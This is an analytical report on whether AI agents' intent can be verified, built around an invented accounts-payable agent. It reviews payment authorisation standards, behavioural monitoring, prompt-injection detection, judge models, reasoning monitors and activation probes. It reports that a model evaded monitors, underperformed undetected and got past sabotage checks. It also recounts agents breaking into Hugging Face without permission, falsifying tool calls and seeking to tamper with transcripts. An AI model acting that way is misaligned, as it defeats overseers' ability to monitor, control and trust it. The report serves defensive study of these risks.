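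Fourez (2026) announced the standard for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. He asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what its user asked and nothing more, and says the standard gives cryptographic proof of authorisation. That proof only partly answers his question, because a purchase can be authorised without being the one the customer wanted. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that intent cannot be verified at all. They consider the cryptography sound but the name misleading. The standard binds the amount, merchant and time window, but auditors and users may infer from its name that it also establishes what the person meant.

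Fourez says the same concerns apply to agents that handle procurement for a company. The specification covers card purchases, so the invented company would need an equivalent for its bank transfers. A finance manager could sign the list of accounts on file and the €10,000 limit. But if the manager believed a forged letter and added the thief's account, the signature would still be valid. It would prove who approved the account, which helps in a dispute but doesn't stop the payment.

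The standard may still change. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. A payments working group there will develop it further. Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance explains that Google has contributed a related protocol, which sets out how users define what an agent may do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, is working on its own framework for sharing what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

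### Intent-based access control as a product

Vendors and consultants often combine declarations, signatures and monitoring under the name "intent-based access control". Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, published by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, describes it as checking, for each request, whether the agent has declared its task in a cryptographically verifiable way, whether its actions so far match the behaviour expected for that task, and whether the permission it requests exceeds what the task needs. The agent's credentials are temporary, as in He and Yu's design, but each one covers a whole task instead of a single action.

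An incident at a large, unnamed retailer prompted Banerjee's proposal. An agent that could read transaction records and write to a staging ledger combined these permissions in a way that badly disrupted the company's account reconciliation. Nobody had stolen a credential or broken a rule. Outsiders can't check the story, and it supports his proposal less than it seems to. If reconciliation needed both permissions, a credential for that task would have included both. A declared purpose would have helped only if it restricted which entries the agent could write, and Banerjee says nobody had foreseen the combination. Monitoring might have caught it if the sequence looked unusual enough.

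Short-lived credentials have a clearer benefit, which doesn't depend on judging intent. Someone who steals one gets access to a single task for a short time. Banerjee says he has seen this contain damage in production, though he gives no figures.

Apelblat, in *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, recommends giving every agent an "intent profile" that states its approved objectives, its limits and the conditions for its access. He runs Token Security, which sells such controls. According to Help Net Security's *Token Security advances AI agent protection with intent-based controls*, the company claims its platform determines what agents are supposed to do and intervenes when their intent changes. The announcement contains no test results. BigID (2026), another vendor, claims its monitoring flags actions that stray from an agent's intent even when the agent has permission for them. A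 buyer should ask both companies who writes the statement of intent and how often their software flags acceptable work.

### A loose purpose and a tight one

The answer to the second question depends partly on the wording of the purpose. A loosely worded purpose for the accounts-payable agent might be: "Handle supplier invoices and related queries so that the company pays its suppliers correctly and on time."

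A tight version might read:

- Job: match each invoice in the supplier mailbox with its purchase order, and prepare the payment.
- Reading: open messages in the mailbox and the orders that the invoices name, and nothing else.
- Paying: pay each invoice once, for the exact amount on the order, up to €10,000, to the account in the supplier's record.
- Writing: email only the supplier that sent the invoice, and only about that invoice.
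- Anything else: pass it to a clerk.
- Expiry: the end of the working day.

The table applies both versions to the same five actions, reading the loose one generously. All the payments go to accounts on file, so the earlier fixed limits don't settle any of these cases. The cases and figures are illustrative.

| Action | Acceptable? | Loose purpose | Tight purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a €4,200 invoice that matches its order | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
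| Pay a €1,840 invoice that is €40 above its order because of an agreed delivery charge | Yes | Allowed | Flagged: false alarm |
| Open a supplier's payment history to answer its question about a credit note | Yes | Allowed | Flagged: false alarm |
| Open the payment histories of 12 other suppliers because an email asks for a "reconciliation" | No | Allowed: missed | Flagged |
| Pay a €2,800 invoice that matches its order, for goods that never arrived | No | Allowed: missed | Allowed: missed |

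The loose purpose causes no false alarms but misses both improper actions. The tight one catches one of them but also flags two of the three acceptable actions. Its false alarm rate would be much lower on an ordinary day, since most invoices match their orders. But if five of 60 invoices included a delivery charge and three others led to a question about past payments, a clerk would still get eight unnecessary queries.

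Better wording can avoid some of these errors. The company could let the agent open the payment history of any supplier with an invoice in the mailbox, which would remove one false alarm and still flag the request about the 12 others. It could also let invoices exceed the order by up to €50 for delivery. That would remove the other false alarm, but a dishonest supplier could then add €50 to every invoice. To catch the payment for missing goods, the purpose would have to require proof of delivery, and the enforcement point would need access to the warehouse's records.

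Ordinary code can check most of the tight version, because it lists amounts, accounts and named records. Words like "related" and "correctly" in the loose version need interpretation, and a stricter reader might have rejected the reconciliation too. The company could use both versions, allowing calls that fit the tight one, refusing calls that fall outside the loose one, and judging those in between. The call for the 12 payment histories would fall in between, and the most useful fact for judging it would be that the request came from an email, not from the finance department.

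## Collecting signals from the agent's behaviour and inputs

The source of that request is a signal, an observable fact that serves as evidence about an agent. A gateway between the agent and its tools can log most signals without any access to the model's reasoning. Every signal has both innocent and worrying explanations, so *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats unexpected behaviour as evidence to weigh, without assuming that anything has failed.

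### Where instructions and data come from

Provenance is the record of where information or an instruction came from. Shi and colleagues give the highest trust to the company's own instructions and logged-in users, and the lowest to unverified outside material. Retrieved documents and tool results fall in between, with internal ones ranked above those from the internet or a third party. If the agent starts opening payment histories because an email told it to, it is probably serving the sender's goal rather than the company's.

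However, outsiders supply most of the information an accounts-payable agent needs, so a system that flagged every action based on low-ranked text would flag all 60 invoices a day. Tracking instructions and values separately helps, because an invoice has to supply an amount but should not give the agent a task.

Provenance identifies the channel a message came through, but it is weak evidence that the sender is honest. A thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox writes from the right address. The original source can also disappear from the record. If one agent summarises an email and another reads the summary, the text seems to come from inside the company. Shi and colleagues cite research on "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions spread from agent to agent in this way.

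### Which tool the agent calls

For each call, the gateway can record the tool's name, owner and version, and whether its publisher signed it. Shi and colleagues give high trust to functions on the company's own machines, signed software and authenticated first-party services, and low trust to unverified extensions and tools that run newly written code. Many unverified tools are available, and Shi and colleagues cite a count of more than 34,000 third-party endpoints in one store for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

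A call to an unfamiliar tool may mean that an attacker wrote the tool's description to attract the agent, or that someone in finance recently installed a new PDF reader.

A trustworthy tool can still return untrustworthy material, as the company's own mailbox tool does when it delivers whatever suppliers write. Shi and colleagues therefore rate a tool's expected output separately from the tool itself. They trust a short structured reply more than a raw web page, which has more room for hidden instructions.

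### The order, volume and timing of calls

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tries to link attacks on different agents to the same attacker. It counts single calls and runs of two or three consecutive calls, and records what an agent does after a call fails, how long it waits between calls, and how much data each call carries.

If the accounts-payable agent prepares a payment without looking up the order, something in the invoice may have caused it to skip the check. If it opens hundreds of supplier records in a few minutes, somebody may be using it to copy the supplier list.

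An agent's ordinary mistakes can look like an attack. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, in which the model had made something up, such as a file that didn't exist. About four-fifths of those runs had failed, so successful runs would probably contain fewer. An agent that invents an order number, gets an error and tries three others looks much like an attacker probing the database. High volume may also have an innocent cause, such as month-end work or a backlog after an outage.

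The normal number of tool calls also depends on the job. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub and found an average of 45.6 per session. The accounts-payable agent makes four per invoice, so a limit copied from one to the other would be useless. Even a well-chosen limit misses the forged invoice, because the agent processes it with the usual four calls in the usual order.

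### Access outside the declared purpose

The gateway can compare the records and services in each call with the agent's declared purpose. A call outside that purpose suggests that the agent has taken on another task or that somebody has stolen its credentials. A common innocent explanation is that the declared purpose is out of date, perhaps because finance asked the agent to handle credit notes and nobody updated it.

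Microsoft offers a related check in Entra ID Protection, its service for detecting compromised accounts. The service flags an agent that accesses resources it doesn't usually use, or that tries and fails to open resources it has no permission for. Comparing an agent with its usual behaviour can flag legitimate work, such as its first credit note, and miss improper access that has been routine from the start, such as reading personnel files every night. A company therefore also needs to compare the agent's access with its purpose, though neither comparison detects misuse of a record that the agent is supposed to use.

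### Uncertainty and consistency

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. When it spreads the probability over many options while producing a fact such as an account number, it may be guessing. Shi and colleagues use this spread to measure the agent's certainty. They measure consistency by having the agent work through the same question several times and comparing its conclusions.

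Both signals reflect whether the agent has its facts right more than what it is trying to do. A blurred scan or a vague request will lower them. An injection might also cause inconsistency, if the agent obeyed the planted line in two runs out of five. The runs would have to avoid making real payments, and five runs cost about five times as much as one.

The evidence for the uncertainty signal is weak. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) monitored 2,823 live agent runs. Four sets of these runs included a measure of how improbable the model's own words were, and removing it made no difference to the main detector. The study tested for failures rather than attacks, but there is little reason to expect better results with fraud, because the thief's account number is printed on the invoice and the model can copy it with near-total certainty.

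### Building a behavioural baseline

Several of these signals are hard to interpret until the company knows what is normal for the agent. The system therefore compares new activity with a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of the agent's usual activity that can be as simple as a few averages. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that, over the last 30 days, had a 95th-percentile response time of 220 milliseconds, a 3% refusal rate and an average trade of $5,000. The agent's documentation promised responses in under 200 milliseconds, so the system raises a flag. The cause could be a change in the model, a busy machine or tampering, and the system can't tell which from the response time alone.

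Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, build a more detailed baseline from gateway logs:

1. Collect normal runs, recording each tool's inputs, its outputs and its place in the order.
2. Sort the tools into levels according to which calls come before which. Tools on the same level may run in either order.
3. Split each run into short units that follow the levels.
4. Have a language model summarise the conditions under which each unit occurs.

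The system then checks whether each unit of a new run has occurred before and, if so, whether its conditions hold. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent normally sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. If it sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of calls would be familiar but the conditions would not hold.

For the accounts-payable agent, one condition might be that the account on the payment matches the supplier's record. That would catch the forged invoice, but it is the familiar rule about accounts on file, learned from logs instead of written by a person. The system would learn it only if the summary happened to mention the account. The method also never discards a pattern it has learned, so it would treat an attack already in the logs as normal.

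The company also has to decide how unusual an agent's behaviour must be to raise an alert. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a detector for missing log entries. A simple count of events found 71% of the omissions, because honest agents often work in bursts. A statistical model of the order in which events usually occur found 92.3%, and most of the omissions it missed involved retry sequences that were not in its training data. The model raises an alert when a sequence is less probable than 95% of the sequences it was trained on. By design, this threshold flags about one normal sequence in 20, which would be three invoices a day for the invented company.

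False alarms also arise when the live sample and the samples used to set the threshold differ in size. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about 90% in that case. Suppose the accounts-payable agent emails the supplier for about 10% of invoices. Over a month of 1,200 invoices, chance rarely moves that share by more than two percentage points, so the company sets its alarm at two points. If it then applies the alarm to batches of eight invoices, about an hour's work, every batch sets it off, because the share in a batch can only be 0%, 12.5%, 25% and so on, none of which is within two points of 10%. The company should set the threshold from past batches of eight.

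### Why methods made for employees transfer badly

Behavioural monitoring is already difficult with people. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that employees' habits change, that a model trained at one company rarely suits another, and that existing systems produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

Some of the most useful clues for judging human users are lost with agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, notes that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. and contact dozens of services within seconds. An agent can also sign in without the device, location and extra login checks that Microsoft uses to judge people. NIST's example of an accountant logging in at night from an unfamiliar place has no real equivalent for agents.

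A human baseline makes sense when an outside service expects a human. In their reconstruction of the Doubao phone incident, Shi and colleagues mark the agent down because its taps came less than 100 milliseconds apart. That timing was a good guide to how WeChat would react, but the same test would penalise the accounts-payable agent for being fast.

An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly when its model or the surrounding software, called the harness, changes. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents and could identify which one had produced a run from its pattern of actions 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. In the same harness, Claude 3.7 averaged 33.6 steps per task and Claude 4 averaged 64.8. An alarm tuned to the older model's activity volume could have flagged the upgrade as an attack. Claude 3.5 averaged 32.7 steps in one harness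 and 13.0 in another.

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) makes the same point about web-browsing agents, whose traces depend on the combination of model and harness. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent's pattern of tool use should vary little between runs, but only if its tools and system prompt stay the same. A company should therefore rebuild the baseline whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the harness. It could run last month's invoices through a test copy of the new version to avoid a month of live work without a usable baseline.

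Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because some of them rarely vary what they do. Oderinwale measured the variety of each agent's actions in bits, where zero means the agent always does the same thing. Scores ranged from zero, for one tightly scripted agent, to 5.76. The accounts-payable agent would be near the low end, so any departure from its routine should stand out.

### What detection studies have found

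*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests whether a detector needs the content of an agent's tool calls. Its main measure is the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector given only the tool names, the length of the replies and a scrambled code for the inputs scored 0.64. With the text of the inputs and replies, the same detector scored 0.917, and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975.

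He also found a testing flaw that can make weak detectors look good. When the training and test data contained the same tasks, the detector that used no text scored 0.898 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. A buyer should ask whether a vendor tested its product on tasks that were not in the training data.

The studies that give enough detail to compare produced very different results:

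| Study | Test data | Attacks or anomalies caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, decision trees | Sessions from a collection of 605 normal and 3,797 attacked, on unseen tasks | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, same method | Sessions from a collection of 502 normal and 497 attacked, mostly short | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated procurement agent | 93.3% | About 6% (calculated) |
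| Liu and colleagues | 140 altered sequences in a company's own attack exercise | 94.3% | Not given |
| Del Rosario | 15 normal and 15 malicious traces | 60% | 66.7% |

Liu and colleagues don't state a false alarm rate for the procurement agent, but their other figures are consistent with about 18 false alarms in a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, or about 6% of the normal runs. The same calculation gives false alarm rates from 1% to 22% for the four other language models they tried as the checker.

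In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on security data and had it label 30 workflow traces. It labelled none of the 15 normal traces benign, calling ten malicious and five suspicious. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model classified this as data theft. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which was about attacks. Thirty traces are too few for a precise error rate, but the model was not good at spotting attacks even though it had scored 74% on a multiple-choice security test.

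Even the better rates are a burden when fraud is rare. If one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, a 7.1% false alarm rate means about 142 false alarms for every fraudulent payment. A clerk who handles 60 invoices a day would get about four false alarms daily.

Most of the test attacks were artificial. *TrajAD* (2026), for example, created its anomalies by altering good runs. Zavrak's normal sessions came from eight models, but the attacked sessions in his main dataset all came from one, so his detector may have been partly detecting that model's style.

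To stop a payment, a detector must also work before the payment goes through. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, and all of Microsoft's agent detections currently run offline, so neither is suited to this. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* raised its alarms one step after the trouble began, which is too late if the payment is the first visible sign. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) takes 32 milliseconds per check, compared with 556 to 734 for a language model acting as judge, but its good results come from synthetic benchmarks.

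### A supplier asks for new bank details

Suppose the company receives an email in a known supplier's name, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for its record to be updated before the next payment run. The accounts-payable agent opens the email, looks up the supplier and requests the change. The enforcement point holds the call. The table shows what each signal would contain at that moment if the email were genuine and if it were fraudulent. The details are illustrative.

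| Signal | Real request | Fraud | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction and the account number | An outside email | An outside email | No |
| Sender's address | The supplier's usual one | A lookalike, or the usual one if the thief controls the mailbox | Sometimes |
| Tool | The company's own supplier database | The same | No |
| Order of calls | Open message, look up supplier, change account | The same | No |
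| Volume and timing | One change, on Tuesday at 10:40 | The same, unless the thief impersonates several suppliers at once | Rarely |
| Declared purpose | Outside the tight version | Outside the tight version | No |
| Model's certainty | High: the number is clearly printed | High: the number is clearly printed | No |
| Repeated runs | All five request the change | All five request the change | No |

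The source, the order of calls and the declared purpose all distinguish this request from an ordinary invoice, which is a good reason to hold it. But an honest supplier who had changed banks would produce the same signals. Combining them would give stronger evidence that the request is unusual, but wouldn't help distinguish fraud from a real change of bank. The sender's address is more useful, but if thieves used a lookalike address in 60% of attempts, checking it would still miss the other 40%.

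In the closest experiment, Zavrak's detector caught just 36.8% of the 57 sessions in which attackers changed only the input to a tool, such as a file path. Those sessions involved calendars, files and web searches, not payments. The bank-details case may be harder because a legitimate change of bank also puts an unfamiliar account number into the call, so the text may contain nothing a detector could use to identify an attack.

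To tell the two apart, the company needs evidence from outside the agent's activity. A clerk can phone the supplier using the number in the company's own records rather than the one in the email, which a thief could have supplied along with the account number.

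## Using a model to infer what the agent is trying to do

A clerk can verify one change of bank details by phone, but the accounts-payable agent makes about 240 tool calls a day, too many to check this way. For most tool calls, the company needs a quicker way to estimate what the agent is trying to do, which is called its inferred intent. A model can infer this from the proposed action, from the reasoning the agent writes before it acts, or from the agent's activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

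| | Judge model | Reasoning monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The task, the earlier steps and the proposed action | The agent's written reasoning, usually with its actions | The activations while the agent works |
| Output | Fits or doesn't fit, with a short explanation | A flag or a score | A score without an explanation |
| Cost | One call to a large model for each action | The same, and more when the reasoning is long | Low once trained, but training needs labelled examples |
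| Delay | About a second per action | Longer for long reasoning | Very short, and it can run while the model is still writing |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can log the agent's calls | Anyone who can see the full reasoning | Anyone who runs the model on their own machines |

The last row limits the invented company's choice because the company rents its model from a provider. The provider doesn't share the activations, and it may show customers only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

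### Comparing the task with the proposed action

A judge model is a second model that reads an agent's task, its proposed action and sometimes its reasoning, and classifies them as consistent or not. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AlignmentCheck. It is part of an open-source set of security tools that Meta uses in production, although Meta still labels AlignmentCheck experimental.

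The judge model receives the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier steps cut to a fixed length, and the latest action with the reasoning behind it. It writes an observation and a brief explanation, then returns true or false. Its instructions are lenient and allow actions that relate to the request without directly advancing it, as well as unrelated actions with no apparent effect, such as waiting.

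In one test case, a user asked an agent to put Halloween goods in a shopping cart. A tool's reply contained planted instructions to start over and list the user's saved apartments, and the agent followed them. All six Llama models that served as judges flagged this action. But the smallest, with one billion parameters, explained its verdict by describing a search for product numbers instead of the action it was judging. A judge's explanation therefore may not give the real grounds for its verdict, even when the verdict is correct.

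Chennabasappa and colleagues ran two larger tests. The first used 600 scenarios with simulated email, calendar and messaging apps, and half of the scenarios contained an injection. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught more than 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless cases. At that rate, the accounts-payable agent would set off one or two false alarms a day.

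The second test replayed saved AgentDojo runs by ten language models. Each model had done the tasks once with an attack and once without. The test also included PromptGuard 2, a much smaller model that scans incoming text for typical attack phrases. The last column below is calculated from the fall in completed tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful ordinary runs wrongly flagged |
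|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% | – |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% | 9.7% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% | 10.6% |

Chennabasappa and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks modest. It looks larger as a false alarm rate, because AlignmentCheck flagged about one in ten of the runs that had gone well. At that rate, the invented company would have six invoices wrongly flagged each day. The rate may be so much higher than 2.5% because a run contains several steps, and a false alarm at any of them flags the whole run.

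The test also overstates how well the defences work, for two reasons. All the attacks used the same template, without the rewording that Ma and colleagues tried. A run also counted as defended if a flag appeared at any point, even after the harmful call.

Holding each call until the verdict arrived would add little delay. In a published example, AlignmentCheck took 860 milliseconds to judge one step and 1,490 to judge the next, so an invoice with four calls would take between three and six seconds longer. PromptGuard 2 needs about 92 milliseconds for about a page of text on a data-centre processor. The expense comes mainly from running a large model as the judge. Small Llama models also blocked attacks, but they blocked too much legitimate work to be of much use. Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring checks that run only when the stakes are high. The invented company could do this by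 sending the judge only the actions it rated 3.

Text can mislead a judge model just as it can mislead an agent. AlignmentCheck therefore passes the judge only the agent's reasoning and actions, not tool results. This keeps most planted text away from the judge, but the judge also doesn't receive the invoice. It would probably conclude that a requested payment of €4,200 for a matching order serves the company's purpose.

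The judge would be more likely to catch this if the agent had written that it was using a new account because the email told it to. Chennabasappa and colleagues say AlignmentCheck works partly because agents often write such things. A judge like this is therefore partly a reasoning monitor, so it works less well if agents stop writing down their reasons.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A log of tool calls records what an agent did, but this text can also show whether the agent considered the action out of bounds. During the attack on Hugging Face that Forrester cites, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

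However, a model can act for reasons it doesn't write down. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with faulty rewards, so they learned to score well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. This is known as reward hacking. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read their reasoning and tried to detect the reward hacking. Most of its serious errors were cases it missed. It did better when the reasoning was long and contained a draft of the answer, because it could then check whether the draft was plausible.

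Replacing the GPT-4.1 mini monitor with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna helped only a little, raising the study's two main scores by an average of 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor scored high only if it both caught bad cases and left good ones alone. In one task, the faulty reward had taught the models a bias about model identity that their reasoning rarely mentioned, and the stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weaker one. A company that got poor results from its monitor could therefore spend a lot on a larger one and see almost no difference.

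These models had been deliberately trained on faulty rewards, and an ordinary commercial model may reveal more, but the newest evidence on commercial models is not encouraging.

### How much the newest models reveal

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. It also got past OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tasks.

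The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial" decrease in monitorability across most output lengths. Forkast reports that Astra's score for controlling its own reasoning text rose to 60.9%, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast describes this as an improvement, but it is a problem for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request can also leave things out.

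OpenAI notes that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, an instruction a customer's agent would not normally receive. OpenAI has also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model can do those without writing much down. That is less reassuring for accounts payable than for most work, because matching an invoice to an order needs very little reasoning.

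OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This may well reflect better behaviour, and other evaluations support this. But if the flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, Astra could also have received fewer because its reasoning revealed less.

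Reasoning text may become even less useful. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

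Most customers couldn't read the raw text of the model's reasoning. OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive, and even outside investigators it had invited could publish only 30 verbatim snippets. When a company rents its model, the provider is better placed to monitor the reasoning. OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". That monitoring looks for misaligned behaviour in general, so the invented company would still need its own check that a payment fitted its business.

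### Reading the model's activations

OpenAI concludes from the Astra results that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. One candidate is the activation probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise patterns in a model's activations and doesn't depend on what the model writes.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used such a monitor to look for reward hacking:

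1. The researchers had models either answer directly or first write a chain of thought of about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
2. As each model wrote, they recorded the activations in its last four layers.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, converted each layer's numbers into a list of 8,000 features, few of which are active at once.
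4. The monitor turned these features into a score and flagged reward hacking if the score passed 0.5.

The monitor works while the model is still writing its reasoning, so it could in principle stop an agent before the agent makes a tool call. It adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

Reliable training examples are hard to find. The same study used a language model to sort answers into honest attempts and attempts to game the scoring. A probe trained on such labels will pick up the labelling model's mistakes. It will also learn only the kind of misbehaviour in the examples, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe for reward hacking to react to a planted instruction.

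To build a probe for the accounts-payable agent, the security team could run last year's invoices through the model twice, once unchanged and once with planted lines added, and train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The company would need a model whose weights it could download and run itself, and would have to retrain the probe whenever it changed models. If the downloadable model was more easily fooled than the rented one, the probe might not compensate for that weakness.

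The forged invoice is difficult for all three methods because the agent may be trying to do what the company wants but with false information. An agent that treats the line about the new bank as an instruction may leave some trace of this in its reasoning or activations. But an agent may instead copy the account number from the invoice, as it copies the amount, while trying to pay the right supplier. In that case, even a perfect reading of its aim would not reveal the fraud.

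### Motive in the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack shows how well investigators can establish a motive from extensive logs. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in while they were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examines why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They analysed this material using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

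A language model tagged every motive it found in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
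| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping its peers | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or nearly four motives per agent. When the model had to choose a primary motive, it chose understanding the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the first, whereas Forrester describes the models as searching for answers. But METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have looked for another agent's records for some reason other than the solution in them. It also says its researchers didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

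The model that did the tagging, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis, which reviewed the first, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no evidence that the model was lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

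The results also depended on how strict the investigators' search criteria were. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one falsified tool call, in which the agent had replaced the real command or its output. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

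The agents did not have permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, even though their motive is uncertain. METR found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that they lacked permission, and in the sample it checked, it saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. Motive matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide how to retrain the model or whether to use it again.

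### The case against "verified" intent

METR was asking about the agents' motives. Bhatia and Neuman are concerned with a different kind of intent, what the user wanted, and they argue that nobody can verify whether an agent's action matches it. They go further than their complaint about the name of Mastercard's standard, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Before an action goes ahead, an access system can ask whether the action follows the rules, and whether it does what the user wanted.
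2. The first question has a definite answer that anyone can confirm later. A payment either exceeded €10,000 or it didn't.
3. The second question has no such answer, because intent has no formal definition against which to check an action.
4. Nothing settles the second question afterwards either. What the user wanted was a state of mind, which nobody else can observe. Feedback is some evidence of it, but people judge an action partly by how it turned out.
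5. To call something verified is to claim that somebody has confirmed it to be true.
6. It is therefore a mistake to call a match with the user's intent verified. A system can only estimate it.

Bhatia and Neuman say that nobody has stated this property precisely. Their argument doesn't rely on Rice's theorem, which Shi and colleagues apply to precisely stated properties.

The third premise is weaker for a company than for a person with a digital assistant, because a company can write down much of what it wants. If the tight declared purpose requires a payment to match the order and go to an account on file, those requirements fall under the first question. Some of the second question always remains, such as whether a clerk who asked the agent to "clear" a duplicate invoice wanted it paid or deleted.

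The fourth premise is too strong. If the real supplier complains a month later that it never received payment, and the bank traces the money to a thief, everyone will agree that the company didn't want to make that payment. That conclusion is as certain as most facts in business, even without access to anyone's state of mind. The premise holds up better for ordinary mistakes, because the clerk may not remember exactly what she meant, or may decide that she meant whatever worked out well. A company will therefore get good evidence about some of its agent's actions, mostly the disastrous ones, and poor evidence about the rest, which makes an intent score hard to calibrate.

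The argument needs some changes before it applies to an agent's own motives. Whoever runs the model can record its activations, and so can inspect its internal state more directly than a person's. But there is no agreed method for reading a motive from activations, and a probe trained on a judge's labels can't independently check that judge. The conclusion is therefore much the same for now, though research might remove these limitations.

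### How courts and auditors infer intent

One reply to Bhatia and Neuman is that people establish intent all the time. A court can't convict somebody of fraud without finding that the person meant to deceive. It has no access to the defendant's mind, so it infers intent from evidence such as letters, bank records and lies told to investigators. Auditors must also consider whether a false figure in the accounts is a mistake or deliberate. If such inferences can justify a prison sentence, they should also be enough to justify holding up a payment.

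The reply shows that it can be reasonable to act on an estimate of intent. Bhatia and Neuman don't deny this, and they want systems to produce such estimates. They object to presenting an estimate as a certainty, and the comparison with courts supports them. A criminal court in England or the United States requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually asks only whether something is more likely than not. Everyone knows which standard the court has applied, but an intent score of 0.8 from a judge model has no such settled meaning.

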